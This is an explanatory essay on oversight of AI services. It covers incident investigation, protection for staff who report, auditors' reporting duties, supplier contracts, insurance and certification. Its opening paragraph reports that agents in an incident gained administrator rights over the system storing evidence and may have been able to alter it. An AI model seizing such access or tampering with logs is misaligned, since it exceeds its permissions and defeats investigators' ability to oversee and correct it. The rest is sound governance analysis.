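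Evidence from an AI incident needs more careful preservation than wreckage because agents may be able to alter it. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it, so METR could not completely rule out that they had altered the messages, though it thought this unlikely. Developers should automatically copy agents' logs to storage that the agents cannot reach. They should also keep any model involved in an incident in a secure environment where investigators can run it.

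Companies might be less open if they are forced to cooperate. METR valued the cooperation of OpenAI's staff, and an official with a court order may have to deal with a company's lawyers instead. It therefore makes sense to investigate minor incidents voluntarily and compel companies to cooperate only after serious ones. Until a law exists, a developer can bind itself by contract. Its board could appoint an investigator before anything goes wrong, pay the fee into a separate account, and agree that only an outside arbitrator may end the work early. A small recruitment vendor could not afford this alone, but its insurer could keep an investigator available for many vendors. Employers could refuse to buy the software unless the vendor agrees to cooperate with that investigator.

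### Rules for staff, and facts before blame

Employees who deal with an investigator need written rules before the investigation starts. Under these rules, staff could share anything relevant to the investigator's mandate except items on a short list, such as passwords and unfixed security flaws. If staff were unsure whether they could share something, a named manager would answer in writing within a day. Both sides would keep a record of what was shared.

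Aviation's separation of facts from blame also suggests that the company should not use what employees tell an investigator as grounds for punishing them. It could still dismiss someone who sold secrets or destroyed records, as long as it relied on other evidence. Similarly, US courts cannot admit the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but injured people can still sue and prove their case in other ways. An independent person should review a developer's reasons before it dismisses someone who has recently helped an investigator.

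The people who most need this protection may be the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June. They may have misjudged the danger, followed a bad procedure or lacked the authority to stop an important test. Each explanation requires a different remedy, and the staff are more likely to give the true one if they will not lose their jobs for it.

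## Connecting the parts and testing whether they work

A company's compliance team, its auditor and a regulator can each do their job properly and still miss a serious fault if they never tell one another what they know. Suppose an engineer at the recruitment vendor reports that a bias test never took place. The compliance team files the report without passing it on, the auditor samples other records, and the regulator inspects a different vendor. To work as a system, they need duties to share information, and contracts that extend those duties to suppliers.

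### Auditors who talk to staff

An auditor should choose whom to interview from a full list of staff, including contractors and people who left in the past year. Otherwise, management may send the people it has prepared best. No manager should be in the room during the interviews. It helps to ask people what they would have tested with another week, because they can then raise doubts without having to accuse a colleague.

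The auditor can then compare the answers with the company's complaints file. If three engineers mention the missing bias test and the file has no record of it, the reporting channel is failing, even if the company replied promptly to the auditor's test report. The auditor should also trace a few closed cases from the original complaint to the software to see whether anything changed.

California's SB 53 does not protect these conversations, so the audit contract should forbid the company from punishing anyone for what they tell the auditor.

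### Auditors who must tell a regulator

Financial auditors of listed American companies already have a duty to pass on serious findings. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, in the U.S. Code, sets out the steps:

1. An auditor who learns of a possible illegal act works out whether it probably happened. Unless it is clearly trivial, the auditor tells management and makes sure the board's audit committee knows.
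2. The auditor reports to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not dealt with it in time, and this failure is serious enough to justify resigning or departing from the standard audit report.
3. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to send the report to the SEC. The auditor may resign, but must still send it.

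No private party can sue the auditor over the findings in that report, and the SEC can fine an auditor who wilfully fails to send it. The same section requires the audit committee to accept employees' anonymous complaints about accounting. The committee also hires the auditor, so it can pass a complaint straight to someone able to check it.

The SEC's *PRA10A-1 Supporting Statement 2025* (2025) dates the duty to December 1995, six years before Enron collapsed. The duty starts only when the auditor becomes aware of a possible illegal act, so it does little about auditors who prefer not to notice such acts.

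A version for AI services would need a wider trigger, because a dangerous model may break no law and not affect the company's accounts. It could cover serious danger to the public and material breaches of the company's own safety framework. It would also need a deadline for the company's remedy, which Section 10A requires only to be "timely". A deadline of five working days might suit a missing bias test, but an auditor who finds an immediate danger to life should call the regulator the same day.

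Some companies will hide more from an auditor who can report them. Giving the company time to fix the problem and a chance to report itself reduces this risk. The duty to report also helps an auditor who depends on the client for next year's fee, because bad news is easier to deliver when the law requires it.

### Regulators who follow up insiders' reports

Insiders' reports can help a regulator decide where to send its few auditors. Suppose the regulator oversees 200 vendors and can pay for 20 audits a year, and ten of the vendors have a serious fault. If it picks vendors at random and every audit finds any fault present, it will catch one faulty vendor on average. Now suppose insiders report five of the faulty vendors and, mistakenly, ten sound ones. If the regulator audits those 15 and five others at random, it will catch about five faulty vendors.

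The regulator should keep the random audits, because a vendor that frightens its staff into silence would otherwise never be audited. Random audits also protect people who report, by making it harder for a vendor to tell whether a report led to its audit. If 15 of 20 audits are based on reports, an audited vendor can be 75% sure that somebody reported it. Ten more random audits would lower that to 50%. New York City received only two complaints about hiring tools, which shows that a regulator cannot rely on reports alone.

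### Contracts that reach the suppliers

A flow-down clause requires a supplier to impose the same terms on its own suppliers. An employer could include one in its contract with the vendor so that the vendor's promises about logs, audits and reports from outside workers also apply to the AI company and the labelling contractor.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, has written a clause of this kind for large language models that process government data. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the June draft. Contractors had to:

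- name every language model they used, and the companies behind it, within 120 days of starting work unless the contract set another date
- report incidents affecting government data, and any known breach of the clause, within 72 hours
- give 30 days' notice of planned material changes
- oversee the model's developer, either through flow-down terms or by obtaining its attestation that it met the requirements

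An attestation is much weaker than an audit because the buyer still relies on the developer's word. The draft's "unbiased AI principles" also mainly covered accuracy and political neutrality, so a screening tool could meet them and still treat older applicants unfairly.

GSA issued the final clause as a deviation from its usual rules, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy one feature, which gives the buyer notice of a model change, access to the new model and the chance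 to run its own tests. An employer with that right could rerun old applications before the vendor switched models.

A small vendor cannot make a large AI company open its records, but it can ask for a report from a single independent audit that serves all of the company's customers. A federal agency or a group of large employers is better placed to insist on such a report.

### How much the separate checks are worth

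In a hypothetical example, insiders catch and report a certain fault 50% of the time, auditors 40% and a regulator 30%. If the three work independently, they all miss it in 21% of cases (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7).

| Situation | Calculation | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| All three checks work independently | 1 − 0.21 | 79% |
| False records blind the auditor and the regulator in 40% of cases | 0.6 × 79% + 0.4 × 50% | About 67% |
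| The same, and insiders are silent | 0.6 × 58% + 0.4 × 0% | About 35% |

The 58% in the last row is the share the auditor and regulator together catch when the records are true (1 − 0.6 × 0.7). Insiders therefore add 21 percentage points when records are always true and more than 32 when they are sometimes false. A company that falsifies records and also silences its staff removes the check that would have made up for the false records.

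The calculation assumes that false records stop both outside bodies from detecting any of the faults they hide and don't affect insiders. In practice, insiders might catch more of these faults, because somebody had to falsify the records, or fewer, because whoever did it may threaten them. An auditor who reruns the software could also still detect some of them.

It also assumes that every report reaches someone who acts on it. If half of the insiders' reports were lost, their 50% would fall to 25%, and the 67% in the table would fall to about 51%. The duties to pass on information are meant to prevent this. But these duties can make the checks less independent if an auditor looks only where insiders point, so every audit should include a sample the auditor chooses without insiders' help.

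### Liability and insurance

Liability can give companies a reason to open their records to outsiders, which few would otherwise do, but it works poorly on companies with little money. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, explain that American courts judge negligence by weighing the costs and benefits of further precautions. Suppose a $40,000 test would reduce the chance of a $10 million harm by one percentage point. The test prevents $100,000 of expected harm, so a careful company would pay for it. But a vendor with $1 million in assets can lose only that million. The test reduces the vendor's own expected loss by just $10,000, less than the test costs, so the vendor has a financial reason to skip it.

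Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer that would have to pay the $10 million could afford to cut the premium by up to $100,000 for a vendor that ran the test. But an insured company has less to lose and may take less care, which is known as moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect a client's work, charge it more if it is careless, refuse its claims if it breaks the terms and make it pay part of each loss.

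Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but others have charged too little to win customers, or have encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Trout thinks insurance could help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the insured company's customers. For frontier AI, this would probably take a law requiring developers to buy cover for catastrophic risks, ideally from a specialist insurer that they own jointly. The law should not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, because the loss would then stay with the developer.

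Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI, so he has an interest in the idea.

### What insurers have required

Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered AI by default because they didn't mention it. Insurers are now withdrawing some of this "silent" cover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that they are concerned AI can turn one error into thousands of identical claims. The Insurance Services Office drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI.

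Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the new exclusions, but nobody yet knew how many would adopt them. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for lines including errors-and-omissions insurance, which a software vendor would normally rely on if its product failed a client.

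Vendors may not find out which coverage they have lost until they make a claim. The standard exclusion defines generative AI as a model that can create "content or responses", and lawyers could dispute whether a score for a job applicant is a response. John Doyle, who heads the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

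Other insurers have kept the cover but attached conditions. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes limits on AI-related payouts and terms that require clients to disclose how they use and govern AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should go further and make good risk management a condition of full cover, as cyber insurers have long done. This would do more for oversight than an exclusion, which gives the vendor no reward for improving. But a vendor's own answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence unless somebody checks them.

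AIUC uses audits against its own standard, AIUC-1, to decide whether to offer cover and at what price, according to Insurance Journal (2025). LRQA, a partner in the scheme, says certified companies undergo thousands of simulated attacks every quarter, and that certification enabled the voice software company ElevenLabs to insure its AI agents. An insurer that pays claims has a good reason to want accurate audits. But AIUC also profits when more companies seek certificates and policies, so someone outside the scheme should inspect the audits.

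Insurance will remain only a partial solution in the near term. Trout and colleagues report that coverage limits are typically in the tens of millions of dollars, and that some policies exclude large failures at the company supplying the base model. They also estimate that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments. A fault in one base model could therefore affect thousands of employers at once, and many of their policies might exclude it.

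### Certificates and public purchasing

Certificates differ in what they prove. Trout and colleagues compare how four standards and frameworks treat "hallucinations", the false statements that models sometimes produce. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards and a pass in outside tests. The AI framework from NIST, the US standards institute, names the problem and recommends safeguards. The AI Controls Matrix, used in a scheme called STAR for AI, has only a general control for invalid outputs. The international standard ISO 42001 does not mention hallucinations, though it tells organisations to define how they verify their systems. Three of the comparison's authors work for AIUC, but they disclose this and acknowledge that their standard is more rigid and burdensome. An employer should likewise check what a certificate requires on bias.

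If a vendor's certificate lapses, its insurer may have grounds to dispute a claim. This gives the vendor a strong incentive to keep the certificate, but a rejected applicant could go unpaid if the vendor has no money. A better policy would require the insurer to pay the applicant first and then recover the money from the vendor.

Some legislators want to give certified companies a legal defence. Trout and colleagues warn that this could lock a poor standard into law. Without such a law, a certificate will rarely decide an American negligence case, though its supporting records can help a careful company defend itself.

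Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence require audits at a stated assurance level. They also want frontier developers that sell to governments to hold insurance that explicitly covers AI. These purchasing conditions would reach many developers without a general law, but not those that sell nothing to governments, such as a laboratory that uses its models only internally.

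### Measures, and how they mislead

A board or regulator needs figures to judge whether the arrangement works. None is reliable alone.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received and upheld | Whether people use the channel and investigators take them seriously | More reports may mean more trust or more faults; turning away doubtful reports raises the share upheld |
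| Time to reply | Whether cases sit untouched | An automatic message counts as a reply, and staff may close hard cases early |
| Retaliation claims | Whether people suffer for reporting | Frightened people do not claim, and a new law can raise claims without any rise in retaliation |
| Audit findings closed | Whether the company acts on audits | A company can close a finding by rewriting a policy and leaving the software alone |
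| Faults first found by outsiders | What the company and its auditors missed | The number falls if researchers lose access or applicants don't know that software judged them |

Brundage and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, under which people who must meet a target work on the number and neglect its purpose. A company rewarded for closing findings will prefer an auditor who writes findings that are easy to close. Brundage and colleagues suggest also measuring whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. That would expose careless work, but two careful auditors could still agree on a wrong answer if the company gave them the same false records.

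Comparing the faults found by separate checks gives a rough estimate of how many they all missed. Suppose insiders report 25 faults in a year, an auditor working separately finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The auditor found 10 of the insiders' 25, or 40%. If the auditor also found 40% of all faults, there were 20 ÷ 0.4, or 50, in total. The two lists contain 35 different faults, so about 15 remain undiscovered.

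Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method needs independent lists, and it underestimates the total if both groups tend to notice the same obvious faults. It also fails when the lists are too short, such as three faults each, so a regulator or insurer would have to combine figures from many small vendors.

### What the connections cost

Duplicated audits are the easiest cost to avoid. If 40 employers each spent $20,000 auditing the same screening software, they would pay $800,000 in total for much the same work. If they split the cost of one thorough $100,000 audit, each would pay $2,500. Each employer would still have to check how its own recruiters use the software's recommendations, which the shared audit could not cover.

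Responsibility is harder to share. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a personnel employee who uses applicant-rating software for cases it does not suit. The employee was poorly trained, and managers encourage everyone to use the software and leave little time for anything else. A rejected candidate may be entitled to an explanation from the employee, but not from the managers or the developer who shaped the decision. Philosophers call this the "problem of many hands", and every auditor, insurer and regulator adds more people among whom responsibility is divided.

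JDLA recognised in 2021 that responsibility could become unclear, and it intended its map of the ecosystem partly to show who does what at each stage. Such a map is too general to get a particular fault fixed, so each serious finding also needs one named manager who must correct it by a set date. Brundage and colleagues want one lead auditor to answer for the whole audit, even when several firms do the work.

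Sharing information also increases the risk of leaks. If a whistleblower's name goes to five bodies and each has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%. This is another reason to pass on only the facts and leave names with whoever received the report. Audit reports need similar limits. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full version to the board and, in some cases, regulators, and giving the public a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

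### A minimum arrangement and a fuller one

A vendor with 20 employees cannot run the same system as a frontier developer, but it can share much of the work with other vendors.

| Task | Small recruitment vendor | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | An outside mailbox shared with other vendors, open to contractors and customers' recruiters | An anonymous internal channel, direct access to a regulator and an independent adviser, all open to contractors and former staff |
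| Audit | A yearly bias audit by an auditor the vendor does not choose, and a fixed test before each release | A company-wide audit at AAL-2, moving to AAL-3 when auditors are able to provide it |
| Pass on findings | The auditor tells the discrimination regulator about unlawful bias that the vendor leaves uncorrected | The auditor tells a public body about serious dangers and breaches that the board leaves uncorrected |
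| Reach suppliers | Flow-down terms for contractors, and a shared audit report from the AI company | Audit rights over data suppliers and labelling contractors, and a shared audit report for customers |
| Investigate incidents | An investigator whom the insurer keeps available | An investigator appointed in advance, whose work the company cannot end |
| Protect people | A contractual ban on retaliation that suppliers' workers can enforce | The same ban, an independent review before dismissing anyone who reported or helped an auditor, and a fund for legal costs |
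| Publish figures | One page a year, combined with other vendors' figures where numbers are small | Quarterly figures for the board and regulator, and a yearly public report |

If the small vendor spent $2,000 on the mailbox, $20,000 on the audit and $10,000 on staff time, the total before insurance would be $32,000, or 1.6% of an annual revenue of $2 million. Many firms can afford this, provided that employers or the law require it of every vendor. A vendor that screens very many applicants needs more frequent audits than those in the table.

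The developer's version depends more on other people, because a company can hire auditors and appoint an investigator right away but cannot create a regulator with the staff to read their reports. Until such a regulator exists, the developer's audit contract could name an outside recipient for serious findings and give that recipient the right to publish a warning if the board does not act on them.

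A small vendor that cannot afford the full minimum should start by keeping complete logs and a copy of every version it releases. Storage is cheap, and without these records an auditor who arrives a year later cannot find out why the software rejected someone.
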